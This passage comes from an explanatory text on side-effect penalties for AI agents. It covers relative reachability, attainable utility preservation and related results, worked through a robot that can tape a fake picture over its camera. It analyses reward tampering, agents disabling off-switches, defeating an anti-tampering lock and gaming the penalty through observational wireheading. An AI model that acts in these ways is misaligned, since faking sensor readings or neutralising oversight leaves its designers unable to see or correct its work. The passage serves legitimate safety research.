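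But once the robot has incurred the penalty, it has no reason to catch the picture before it lands. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Under the inaction baseline, it would incur the penalty only if the vase broke, so it would close the door.

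This example changed Krakovna's mind about the stepwise baseline. The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline, and on AXRP Krakovna argued that the reward function should prevent bad offsetting. If the agent earned its reward for every step on which the vase was intact, it would not put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward could outweigh the side effects of staying in the rewarded state, and that it gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They also point out that many tasks have no single moment of completion.

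Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that, with the stepwise baseline, an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the spill is compared with a crash.

### The crate and the tape

For the crate robot, the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. The calculations for this robot in this section are original to this text.

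Suppose first that the crate can't come back out but the tape peels off, and that reachability is undiscounted. From the start, the robot can reach all four states. If it pushes the crate in, it can no longer reach the two states with the crate out, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it tapes the lens instead, it can peel the tape off and still reach all four states, so the penalty is 0. The two acts earn the same reward, so the robot tapes the lens at any λ above zero.

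If instead the crate can be moved back out and the tape is permanent, taping makes the two states with a clear lens unreachable and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Pushing incurs no penalty, so the robot pushes the crate.

When both acts are reversible, the undiscounted penalty is zero for both and the tie remains. Discounting doesn't break it. With γᵣ = 0.9, the calculation for pushing is as follows:

| State x | R from the start | R after pushing | Loss |
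|---|---|---|---|
| out, clear | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| in, clear | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| out, taped | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| in, taped | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The losses add up to 0.19, and dividing by four gives 0.0475. Taping gives the same figure, with the roles of crate and lens exchanged. The full set of penalties is:

| Crate comes back out | Tape peels off | Undiscounted: pushing / taping | γᵣ = 0.9: pushing / taping |
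|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 0.5 / 0 | 0.475 / 0.0475 |
| yes | no | 0 / 0.5 | 0.0475 / 0.475 |
| no | no | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.475 / 0.475 |
| yes | yes | 0 / 0 | 0.0475 / 0.0475 |

Relative reachability penalizes an act for making states harder to reach, whether or not the act deceives anyone. It protects a camera only from lasting damage, so it is a poor fit for the problem of sensor tampering. A picture taped over the lens can usually be removed, while the work people want done often has lasting results, so the penalty can be higher for doing the work than for covering the lens.

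Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem with a chemical plant controller that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless waste, and no value of λ corrects this, because the measure treats both kinds of waste the same.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others in the average. This helps in some of the crate cases. If pushing and taping are both permanent, each rules out the starting state. Pushing also rules out "out, taped", and taping also rules out "in, clear". Taping therefore gets a larger penalty than pushing if "in, clear", the state the designers want, has a larger weight than "out, taped", the fake version of it.

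If the tape peels off and the crate is stuck, weights help much less. With γᵣ = 0.9, taping gets the larger penalty only if "in, clear" has over ten times the combined weight of the two states with the crate out. Without discounting, taping gets no penalty whatever the weights. Designers who set such uneven weights would be writing the task into the penalty. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about what people value, but this example needs a great deal of it.

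### How the designers describe the world

So far, the state has included the lens. If the designers describe the world only by where the crate is, there are two states, and taping the lens changes neither the state nor what the robot can reach. Taping then incurs no penalty, even if the tape is permanent. The penalty for pushing the crate is still 0.5 if it can't come back out, and 0.05 if it is retrievable and γᵣ = 0.9. The penalty favours taping over pushing in all of these cases except undiscounted reachability with a retrievable crate, where both acts have a penalty of zero.

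This omission is easy to make. Lindner and colleagues repeat earlier advice from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein not to describe states too finely, since almost any action changes the fine details. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to track billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Even a list that long could leave out a scrap of paper on one lens.

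Even when the state description includes the lens, its level of detail affects the penalties. Suppose the camera can point in nine directions when its lens is clear, and each direction counts as a separate state, giving ten camera states with the taped one. Permanent tape then makes nine tenths of all states unreachable, while pushing a crate in for good still makes half unreachable. If the designers instead distinguish nine places where the crate can stand outside the bay and only one clear view, the penalty is 0.9 for pushing the crate in and 0.5 for permanent tape. In both cases, peelable tape still carries no penalty without discounting.

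The fake also compares better when designers ask for more work, much as it does when they describe the crate in more detail. Suppose the camera has to show several crates, none of which can be taken back out, and one picture can fake them all. Each crate halves the share of states that the robot can still reach after doing the work, so the penalty is 0.5 for one crate, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. The penalty for permanent tape is 0.5 however many crates there are, the same as for one crate and less than for two or more. If everything is reversible instead and γᵣ = 0.9, the penalty with three crates is about 0.064 for the finished work and about 0.043 for the tape.

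### Keeping the tape on and taking it off

The baseline determines how often the penalty applies. With the inaction baseline, the robot receives a penalty of 0.5 on every step for permanent tape, because the baseline world still has a clear lens. At a reward discount of γ = 0.9, these penalties add up to 5. With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives the 0.5 penalty only once, because the taped lens is part of the baseline from then on.

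Suppose the camera sometimes fails to recognise a real crate, so honest work earns 0.9 per step and using the picture earns 1. Over time, the robot earns 9 by working and 10 by faking. If the crate is retrievable and reachability is undiscounted, honest work has no penalty. The inaction baseline then keeps the robot honest at any λ above 1/5 = 0.2, while the stepwise baseline does so only above 1/0.5 = 2.

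The stepwise baseline can also discourage the robot from repairing what it has done. Suppose the tape is removable, γᵣ is 0.9, and someone corrects the reward program so that the picture no longer earns reward. Peeling the tape off counts as a change from the taped world and adds another 0.0475 to the penalty, so a robot with nothing else to gain would leave the tape in place.

The inaction baseline gives the robot a reason to clean up only in some cases. If the crate is out and the lens is taped, peeling the tape off reduces the penalty to zero. If the robot has also pushed the crate in, the penalty is 0.0475 both before and after it peels the tape off. The state with both changes is further from the start than a state with one change, but it is as close to the two one-change states as the start is, and the average is the same.

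A one-off reward gives an agent reason to undo its tampering once it has collected the reward. Suppose the robot earns its reward only the first time the camera shows a crate in the bay. With the inaction baseline, it can tape the lens, collect the reward and peel the tape off on the next step. If the crate can't come back out and γᵣ is 0.9, this incurs a single penalty of 0.0475. Actually putting the crate in the bay incurs a penalty of 0.475 on every step from then on, or 4.75 in total, a hundred times as much. Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting in general as an agent covering its tracks, and peeling off the tape is an example.

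Krakovna's remedy for bad offsetting is to reward the finished state on every step. The crate robot already gets this steady reward, which stops it from dragging the crate back out. But the program bases the reward on what the camera shows, so the robot also has a reason to keep the picture in front of the camera.

### New control over the sensor

The formula counts only losses, so a robot can gain control over its camera without being penalized for it. This can't happen in the simple crate world if reachability is undiscounted, because anything the robot can reach after an action was already reachable before it, by taking that action first. Gains appear when the robot preserves an option that would otherwise have disappeared.

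For example, suppose the camera sits in an open housing that a technician is about to lock permanently. The robot could hold the door open until the technician gives up and leaves. It can also move the crate in and out, tape and untape the lens, and lock the housing at any time. After the visit there are six possible states, because the crate is in or out and the lens is locked away, open and clear, or open and taped.

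If the robot does nothing, it can afterwards reach only the two states with a locked housing, but if it holds the door, it can reach all six. Holding the door makes no state harder to reach, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0, even though the robot has defeated a safeguard against tampering. A version that also counted gains would give a penalty of 4/6, or about 0.67.

Krakovna and colleagues published a parallel result from a grid where an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled it, and agents penalized for both losses and gains did not. With the starting-state baseline, every agent left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that a separately implemented comparison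 gave similar results, except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch grid.

Counting gains also discourages an agent from making useful improvements, and it doesn't help in the original crate example. When everything is reversible and γᵣ is 0.9, both penalties double to 0.095 and remain tied. AUP also counts both gains and losses.

*Low-impact agency* raises the broader concern that a powerful enough agent can do a lot of damage while keeping its options open, because it has so many ways of getting from one state to another. For example, a robot that can remove any glue can put on permanent tape without making the earlier state much harder to reach.

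### Future tasks and distance from the baseline

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. While the agent works on its current task, it earns an extra reward for how well it could carry out an unknown future task, such as putting flowers in the vase. Each future task is to reach some goal state, and in the paper every state is equally likely to be the goal.

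Rewarding future ability alone would again encourage interference. The agent would have a reason to stop a customer from eating the sushi, because eating it makes every future task involving sushi impossible. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that starts from the baseline state. If the real agent needs N steps to reach the goal and the reference agent needs N′, the future task is worth γ^max(N, N′). The real agent therefore gets no extra reward for reaching a goal before the reference agent, and no reward for a goal the reference agent can never reach.

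For the crate robot with everything reversible and γ = 0.9, the four future tasks are worth 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81 from the starting state, or 0.9025 on average. Pushing and taping each reduce the average to 0.855, a drop of 0.0475, which equals the relative reachability penalty. This match is expected, because Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods create the same incentives in deterministic worlds. The robot therefore makes the same choice between crate and tape under either method in every row of the table of penalties.

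The exact version of the method with a reference agent caused no interference and no side effects on any test grid where it could run. The reversibility reward failed whenever the task was irreversible. With two boxes and two coins to collect, for instance, it led to 2 side effects per episode, as many as with no extra reward. On a grid with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural network that estimated the values left about 1 side effect per episode, compared with 3 without the method. None of the grids included a sensor that the agent could fool.

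The equivalence with relative reachability doesn't hold in worlds with chance events, where the definition of interference is still unsettled. If a customer has a 10% chance of coming in to eat the sushi, the agent should leave the sushi alone when the customer comes, but it shouldn't destroy the sushi when nobody does. Krakovna explained on AXRP that averaging over both possibilities blurs this distinction.

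The method also depends on the state description. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* lists the need for complete observability as a drawback. If the description leaves out the lens, no future task can require a clear lens, so the agent can once again tape over it without penalty. Designers could make tasks that need a working camera more likely than others, perhaps by learning from people which tasks matter. But this amounts to weighting the states, and it does little about tape that peels off.

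Distance-based penalties drop reachability and measure how different the current state is from the baseline. The Future of Life Institute post objects that such a distance is the same in both directions, so breaking a vase counts no more than preventing one from breaking. In the crate example, a distance that counts tape and crate as one change each penalises them equally, even when only one of them is permanent. A distance based on how much has moved favours the paper over the crate.

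Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, propose a version in which the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel give the formula. If dₜ is the distance from the baseline at step t, the agent pays γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ for its next action. Added up with discounting over T steps, everything in between cancels, and what remains is

γᵀ d_T − d₀

where d₀ is zero if the agent starts at the baseline. Griffin and colleagues tested these penalties in gridworlds and found that they could prevent side effects while still letting the agent finish its task.

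A penalty on the final state doesn't deter a fake that the agent removes in time. Suppose the crate can't come back out, the tape peels off, and each counts as a distance of 1. The robot could tape the lens on the first step, collect the reward until just before the end, and then peel the tape off. Peeling it off loses one step of reward, worth γᵀ⁻¹, but avoids a penalty of λγᵀ, so it is worthwhile when λ is above 1/γ, or about 1.11 for γ = 0.9. Above that value, the temporary fake beats honest work, because the honest robot can't take the crate back out to avoid the penalty. Below it, the robot keeps either the crate or the picture in place until the end, and both options score the same.

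If the task has no end, the total penalty is zero for both the crate and the tape, however large λ is, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero as T grows.

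## Penalties on changing what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much reward an agent could collect from a state, whereas relative reachability considers only whether the agent can get there. The designers supply extra reward functions that the agent isn't pursuing, and they penalize any act that would make the agent more or less able to pursue them. Alex Turner proposed AUP for very capable agents in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, partly to stop them from acquiring resources and protecting themselves.

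### How AUP measures change

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call the extra reward functions the auxiliary set. For an auxiliary reward function Rᵢ, the attainable utility Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and pursued Rᵢ from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

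and the agent's reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Without the scaling term, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty, even though the goals would be the same. Dividing by Scale prevents this. Adding a positive constant to the auxiliary rewards also leaves the goals the same, but it raises Scale without changing Penalty, so the scaled penalty shrinks. Designers can avoid this by dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead. Either way, Scale is the same for every action in a given state, so it never changes which of two actions has the larger penalty.

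Relative reachability is a special case. Give each state its own auxiliary reward function, which pays only in that state, and count only losses.

The case for the method assumes that designers will get the reward wrong at first. They watch the agent, notice a mistake and correct the reward, and they need an agent that can still do well under the corrected reward. They don't know in advance what the correction will be, but spilled paint gets in the way of many goals on a factory floor. An agent that stays able to pursue a varied set of goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one. On AXRP, Turner gave the extreme example of an agent that dies and so can't achieve any goal.

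Sensor tampering undermines the first part of this story. Designers who judge a robot by its camera feed won't notice a mistake if the feed shows a crate in the bay.

### Why gains count

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable, as well as less, so that its designers can still correct it. Suppose the agent will be switched off unless it intervenes. Disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal, because it can't gain any utility once it is off. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to disabling the switch.

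The comparison with doing nothing has to extend far enough into the future, though. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it disables the switch now, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ). If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so its attainable utility is γ/(1 − γ). The difference is exactly 1, however large the attainable utilities are. With γ = 0.996, they are 250 and 249.

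The remedy is to simulate a longer period of inaction, as Krakovna and colleagues did for delayed effects. The shutdown then happens in the simulation that omits the action, so the penalty is close to the full 250.

Penalizing gains can also catch an agent that secures control over its camera, such as the robot that held the camera housing open until the technician gave up and left. Relative reachability gave no penalty for that. Suppose an auxiliary reward function gives 1 per step when the camera shows two crates, and the robot has only one crate but also has a picture of two. If the robot does nothing, the technician locks the housing and the robot can never earn this reward. If it holds the housing open, it can put up the picture on the next step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The AUP penalty is therefore 9 before scaling. If the auxiliary reward depended on how many crates were really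 in the bay, two crates would be out of reach either way and the penalty would be zero. (This calculation and the later ones for the crate robot are original to this text.)

### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids, most of them adapted from earlier work. In *Options*, a box can get stuck in a corner. In *Damage*, a person paces back and forth across the agent's route. In *Correction*, an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. *Offset* rewards the agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. In *Interference*, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should leave the pallet alone.

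The agent received a reward of 1 for its task. A hidden score also subtracted 2 for the side effect that each grid was built to test. The auxiliary set had 30 reward functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. A version of AUP that learned without a model of the world trained for 6,000 episodes, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. Most of the others planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. An entry of "yes" means that the agent achieved the best outcome available on that grid:

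| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
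| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also counted gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility itself.

Surprisingly, random goals worked, and about five of them were enough in the *Options* grid, even though a random reward function holds no information about boxes or corners. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), stresses the same point. Random goals probably work because attainable utilities rise and fall together, so a wedged box lowers many of them at once.

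When λ was above 1, the agent never finished a task that ended the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary attainable utility to zero, so Penalty equals Scale and the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. The same calculation applies to any action that ends the episode, whether or not it is harmful.

None of the grids let the agent earn its reward without doing the task, so the tests can't show whether an AUP agent would choose to fake reaching a goal. Disabling the off-switch came closest, but that keeps the agent running and doesn't change the reward program's input.

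### The Game of Life tests

The second set of experiments used much larger worlds. In Conway's Game of Life, every cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its state on the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Wainwright and Eckersley turned this into a test of side effects in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). An agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward and which the agent can easily ruin. Cells around the agent stop changing, so even walking past a moving pattern can disrupt it.

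*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, used a single auxiliary reward generated by a neural network. Using thirty random goals would have been infeasible, because the agent would have had to learn how well it could achieve each one in a world with billions of possible states. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a variational autoencoder learned to compress what the agent saw into one number from which it could roughly reconstruct the scene. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain from different situations, and the remaining 3.9 million or so learning the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of the formula averages the penalty over the auxiliary set and drops the scaling term.

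The side-effect score measures how far the final green cells are from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4. The comparison is with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easier version | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Building, with more green cells | 63% | lower than PPO's |
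| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty, which grew with the number of cells that differed from the starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random cells. But the agent earned less reward under it, and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random.

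Turner and colleagues also varied λ on the easier building task. PPO averaged a reward of 31.4 and a side-effect score of 4.25. With λ rising to a final value of 0.1, AUP averaged 30.9 and 2.19. A final value of 0.5 cut the reward to 12.1 and side effects to 0.99, and at 5 the agent stopped moving. Increasing the number of auxiliary rewards to eight cut the task reward to 0.2. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain this drop. In the small grids, extra auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task.

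The SafeLife agents couldn't tamper with their reward either, because the game itself counted the grey and red cells and they had no way to make it miscount. Metoyer's agents could tamper, but the penalty was designed to apply to that one action. Nobody appears to have trained an AUP agent that could choose between doing its task and faking it, so its choice has to be worked out from the formula.

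### Auxiliary rewards that depend on the crate

For the crate robot, the answer depends on what the auxiliary rewards are computed from. In the original example, the picture shows one crate, γ is 0.9, and pushing and taping earn the same observed reward. Suppose there are two auxiliary reward functions, one that gives 1 per step while a crate is in the bay and another that gives 1 per step while the bay is empty.

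Suppose first that both read the true state. If the robot does nothing, it can still push the crate in on the next step, so its attainable utility for a full bay is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Pushing now makes it 10, a change of 1. For an empty bay, doing nothing is worth 10. Pushing leaves 9 if the robot can drag the crate back out and 0 if it can't, a change of 1 or 10. Before scaling, the total penalty for pushing is therefore 2 or 11.

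The penalty for taping the lens is zero, even if the tape never comes off. The crate is still outside and the robot can still push it in at any time, so neither attainable utility changes. For any λ above zero, if the robot acts at all, it tapes the lens.

Now suppose both auxiliary rewards depend on the camera. The figures for pushing stay the same. But taping now makes the bay look full, which is a gain of 1. It also makes it harder for the bay to look empty if the tape peels off, a loss of 1, and impossible if it doesn't, a loss of 10.

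| Crate comes back out | Tape peels off | Auxiliary rewards read the true state: pushing / taping | Auxiliary rewards read the camera: pushing / taping |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 11 / 0 | 11 / 2 |
| yes | no | 2 / 0 | 2 / 11 |
| no | no | 11 / 0 | 11 / 11 |
| yes | yes | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

Scale is 19 throughout, so dividing by it changes none of the comparisons.

Here, accurate auxiliary rewards protect the camera less well than rewards the robot can fool. AUP protects whatever the robot needs to achieve the auxiliary goals, and the robot needs a working camera only for goals that depend on the image rather than on the real crate.

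Designers who want auxiliary rewards based on the true state can add two for the lens, one that rewards keeping it clear and one that rewards keeping it taped. The penalties then match the camera column in every row. The two acts also rank in the same order as under relative reachability, so the fake still gets the smaller penalty when the tape is removable and the work is lasting.

Random rewards over all four states give the same ranking on average, but the ranking from a single draw depends on chance. If everything is reversible and there is only one random auxiliary reward, the robot is as likely to tape the lens as to push the crate, because that reward may happen to give more weight to the lens or to the crate.

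A penalty computed from auxiliary rewards that read the camera can fail to penalize real damage. Suppose the robot could smash the crate beyond repair. If the auxiliary reward reads the true state, the penalty is 9, because smashing the crate destroys an attainable utility of 9. If it reads the camera, the penalty is 0, even if the robot never puts up its picture, because the robot could still do so on the next step and make the bay look full.

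The Game of Life experiments used an auxiliary reward computed from the agent's observations, and Turner gave similar advice on AXRP. Daniel Filan, the host, asked how designers should describe the auxiliary goals, given that people care about the temperature of a gas and not the position of every molecule. Turner suggested using the same format as the main reward. If a robot's main reward comes from a camera, its auxiliary rewards would then come from the camera too, and would have the strengths and faults shown in the right-hand column.

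Filan also pointed out that AUP measures what the robot can do, while the harm in breaking a vase is that its owner can no longer use it. Turner answered that there is a limit to how much people can lose as long as they can correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing. This answer doesn't cover the taped lens, because the designers lose the view that would tell them the robot needs correcting. The crate robot loses nothing, since it knows where the crate is without the camera. Turner made a similar point about manipulation, saying that AUP may make an agent easier to switch off but does little to stop it from misleading people, except where misleading them is a way to gain power.

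### Using the agent's own reward as the auxiliary

In 2020 Turner proposed a different auxiliary reward for highly capable agents: the reward the agent is already pursuing. If the auxiliary reward is for some unrelated goal, such an agent might find a way to become far more able to get what it wants without changing its attainable utility for that goal. Using the agent's own reward prevents this. The penalised reward is never larger than the plain reward, so the most the agent could collect after penalties can't exceed the most it could collect without them. Limiting the unpenalised total therefore limits the penalised total too.

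Turner reached the final formula in four steps. Let V be the attainable utility of a state under the agent's own reward R, sₐ the state that follows action a, and s∅ the state that follows doing nothing. In a world with chance events, V(sₐ) and V(s∅) are expected values.

1. *Own reward.* The penalty is λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅).
2. *Immediate reward ignored.* Q includes the reward for the current step, so the first version penalises an agent for earning anything at all. The second compares only what is attainable afterwards: λ · |V(sₐ) − V(s∅)| / Q(s, ∅).
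3. *New scale.* The denominator grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the same gain counts for less and less. Turner replaced it with V(s) − Q(s, ∅), the amount that the agent forgoes by idling for one step. If that is zero, idling is already the best option and the agent does nothing.
4. *Only increases penalised.* An agent that leaves an opportunity unused, or uses up a one-off reward, becomes less able to earn more. Turner saw no reason to punish that. The final penalty is λ · max(V(sₐ) − V(s∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

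As a check, Turner ran the final version on the off-switch grid. Ordinary AUP without a model disabled the switch for λ up to 1, while the final version did so only for λ up to 0.125.

In that grid, the agent gets its reward only by reaching the goal. If an agent can tamper with its reward sensor, its "own reward" is the observed reward, and becoming better able to earn that reward includes becoming better at faking it.

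### When the picture is already at hand

Suppose the reward program now gives a reward of 1 per step for each crate that the camera shows. There is one real crate, and the robot is holding a picture of five crates. Pushing the real crate in earns 1 per step, and taping the picture over the lens earns 5. As before, γ is 0.9 and the reward depends on the state the robot arrives in.

From any state, the robot can have the picture up within one step and collect 5 per step for good, so V is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 everywhere. That includes the starting state, in which the lens is still clear. The options there are:

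| Action | Reward now | V afterwards | Q | Increase in Q over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| push the crate | 1 | 50 | 46 | 1 |
| tape the lens | 5 | 50 | 50 | 5 |

The first version of the penalty uses the last column, which is the same as the reward column, so the penalty for each act is c times its immediate reward, where c = λ/45. A robot that tapes the lens and then leaves it alone gets 50 − 5c in total, and one that pushes the crate and then stops gets 10 − c. The first total is always five times the second, and both reach zero at c = 10. The robot therefore tapes the lens when c is below 10 and does nothing when c is above 10, so no value of λ makes it push the crate.

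This fits the rule that a penalty can restore honest work only if the fake yields less reward per unit of penalty than the honest work does. Here both yield 10 per unit.

The second version compares values of V, which are all 50, so neither pushing nor taping is penalized, and the robot tapes the lens at every λ. Changing the scale doesn't help, because zero divided by 5 is still zero, and neither does ignoring decreases. Simulating a longer period of inaction doesn't help either, because the picture is still just as easy to reach after ten idle steps. Once the picture is up, idling is the best the robot can do, so under the third and fourth versions it does nothing and leaves the picture in place.

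Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had pointed out that ignoring immediate reward is safe only if an agent that cared only about its next reward would also be safe. A short-sighted crate robot holding the picture would choose a reward of 5 over a reward of 1, so the condition fails.

The result depends partly on when reward is counted. If each step's reward depended on the state the robot leaves rather than the one it enters, the reward for taping would arrive one step later and count as a gain in what the robot could achieve. Versions two to four would then penalize taping, and by five times as much as pushing. But taping would also yield five times as much total reward, 45 against 9, so the robot would still not push the crate at any λ.

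### When the robot has to print the picture first

The later versions do penalise tampering that takes preparation. Suppose the robot has no picture and must spend one step printing it, during which printing earns no reward. V is 50 once the robot has the picture and 0.9 × 50 = 45 before that. If the crate is already in the bay, V is 46 even without a picture, because the real crate earns 1 during the printing step.

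Printing therefore raises V by 5 compared with doing nothing, and pushing raises it by 1. The denominator in the final version is 45 − 0.9 × 45 = 4.5. This gives a penalty of 1.11λ for printing and 0.22λ for pushing. Putting the picture up afterwards is free, as before. The two plans are worth:

- print the picture and tape it up: 45 − 1.11λ
- push the crate in and stop: 10 − 0.22λ

The robot pushes, as intended, when λ is between about 39.4 and 45. Below that range, it tampers by printing the picture. Above that range, it does nothing.

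Turner, like Krakovna, suggested lowering λ slowly from a high value. Turner says this avoids catastrophe if the penalty for a catastrophic plan is well above the penalty for the most far-reaching plan the designers would accept, perhaps ten times as high. Printing carries only five times the penalty of pushing, but the method still works if the designers lower λ in small steps, because the robot pushes the crate first. If they go straight from 50 to 35, the robot prints before they have seen it push, and the camera shows them five crates.

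Hubinger's condition explains the difference between the two examples. A short-sighted robot without a picture would push the crate, since printing one brings no immediate reward. The penalty deters preparation that such a robot would skip anyway, but it doesn't deter a fake that brings immediate reward. If someone leaves a suitable picture in the loading bay, the robot is in the same situation as in the first example.

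Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, found a more general oddity in the final version. In a world without chance events, where the reward depends only on the current state, every step of the best plan carries the same penalty, λ/γ, provided that it beats doing nothing. The penalty per step is the same whether the plan takes over a factory or tidies a shelf. Printing fits this pattern, since its penalty of 1.11λ is λ/0.9. Shah then tried scaling the penalty by a constant, in worlds that change only when the agent acts. This was equivalent to penalizing the agent on every step in proportion to V(s), the reward it could collect from its current state. To Shah this looked more like an instruction to settle for a good-enough result than a measure of impact. It penalizes a robot that can tamper for being well placed to collect observed reward, whether the crates are real or exist only on paper.

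### The dispute over the own-reward version

Krakovna publicly rejected the version that penalizes changes in the agent's ability to earn its own reward. Krakovna argued that a side-effect penalty would be unnecessary if the agent's reward closely matched what people want. It usually doesn't, so preserving the agent's ability to earn that reward protects little that people care about. Random auxiliary rewards at least might cover what people care about.

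Krakovna also expected that an agent whose reward and penalty are exactly opposed would either maximise its reward or do nothing, depending on λ. The robot with the picture in its hand behaves this way. The robot that has to print the picture is a partial exception, although its useful range of λ is narrow.

Krakovna's clearest example is an AI system that earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks makes it better at this, so it is penalized for reading them. If one of its viruses escapes and causes a pandemic, it isn't penalized unless the pandemic makes it better at designing viruses. An own-reward penalty can't prevent side effects of this kind, even in principle. It also doesn't penalize the agent for covering a lens to hide bad work if doing so doesn't help it earn more reward later.

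Turner replied that the aim was different, arguing that agents with the wrong goals cause catastrophes mainly because they seize power to pursue those goals. A penalty on gaining power would therefore prevent the catastrophes without any information about human values. Turner agreed that the own-reward version would do badly in SafeLife and called it wildly inappropriate for such problems, where the danger is a ruined pattern and nobody is competing for control. Turner thought a very capable system would avoid breaking vases anyway, as long as people had power over it.

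Krakovna doubted that power-seeking would be the main danger. Pandemics and accidental nuclear war don't need anyone to take over the world, so a capable AI system could cause one without seeking power. Krakovna also objected that the favourable results in the small grids and SafeLife came from random auxiliary rewards and were weak evidence about the new version, which Turner had tried only on the off-switch grid. Krakovna proposed a test in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first outcome, and not just switch between the other two as λ changes. A tampering test could take the same form, in which the robot could make an honest delivery, put a picture on the lens, or do nothing.

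Turner conceded that Shah and others had given good reasons to think the equations didn't work as well as hoped, but still suspected that some formula could express the idea of pursuing a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. By the 2021 AXRP interview, Turner leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to do this for an agent that maximises a reward. Turner also worried that if such a penalty did work, competing companies would each be tempted to lower λ a little further to get more out of their systems, and that one of them would eventually go too far.

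The two agreed more about ordinary side effects, for which neither wanted to use the agent's own reward as the auxiliary. For a very capable agent, Turner didn't want to simply return to random rewards, because the agent could build a device to hold its auxiliary attainable utilities constant and then gain power without any penalty.

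## Tampering with the penalty itself

A side-effect penalty is calculated from information about the world, usually from observations, a model that predicts what the agent could reach or achieve, and a baseline. An agent that can influence any of these can lower its penalty without lowering its impact, so the penalty is a second measurement it could falsify, in addition to the reward sensor's.

The agent can tamper with the penalty without breaking into the program that computes it. It ranks plans by reward minus penalty, so a plan that makes the penalty low ranks well, however it does so. Even without interference, the baseline is hard to define because, as Krakovna noted on AXRP, it isn't clear what doing nothing means in the real world.

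### A screen that keeps the penalty at zero

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several ways to game AUP. In *observational wireheading*, the agent builds a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing. If the agent switched to an auxiliary goal, the device would show it observations that yielded exactly as much utility for that goal as it could have attained without the device. No attainable utility changes, so the penalty is zero and the agent can pursue its main goal without restraint. Turner credited the idea to Daniel Demski.

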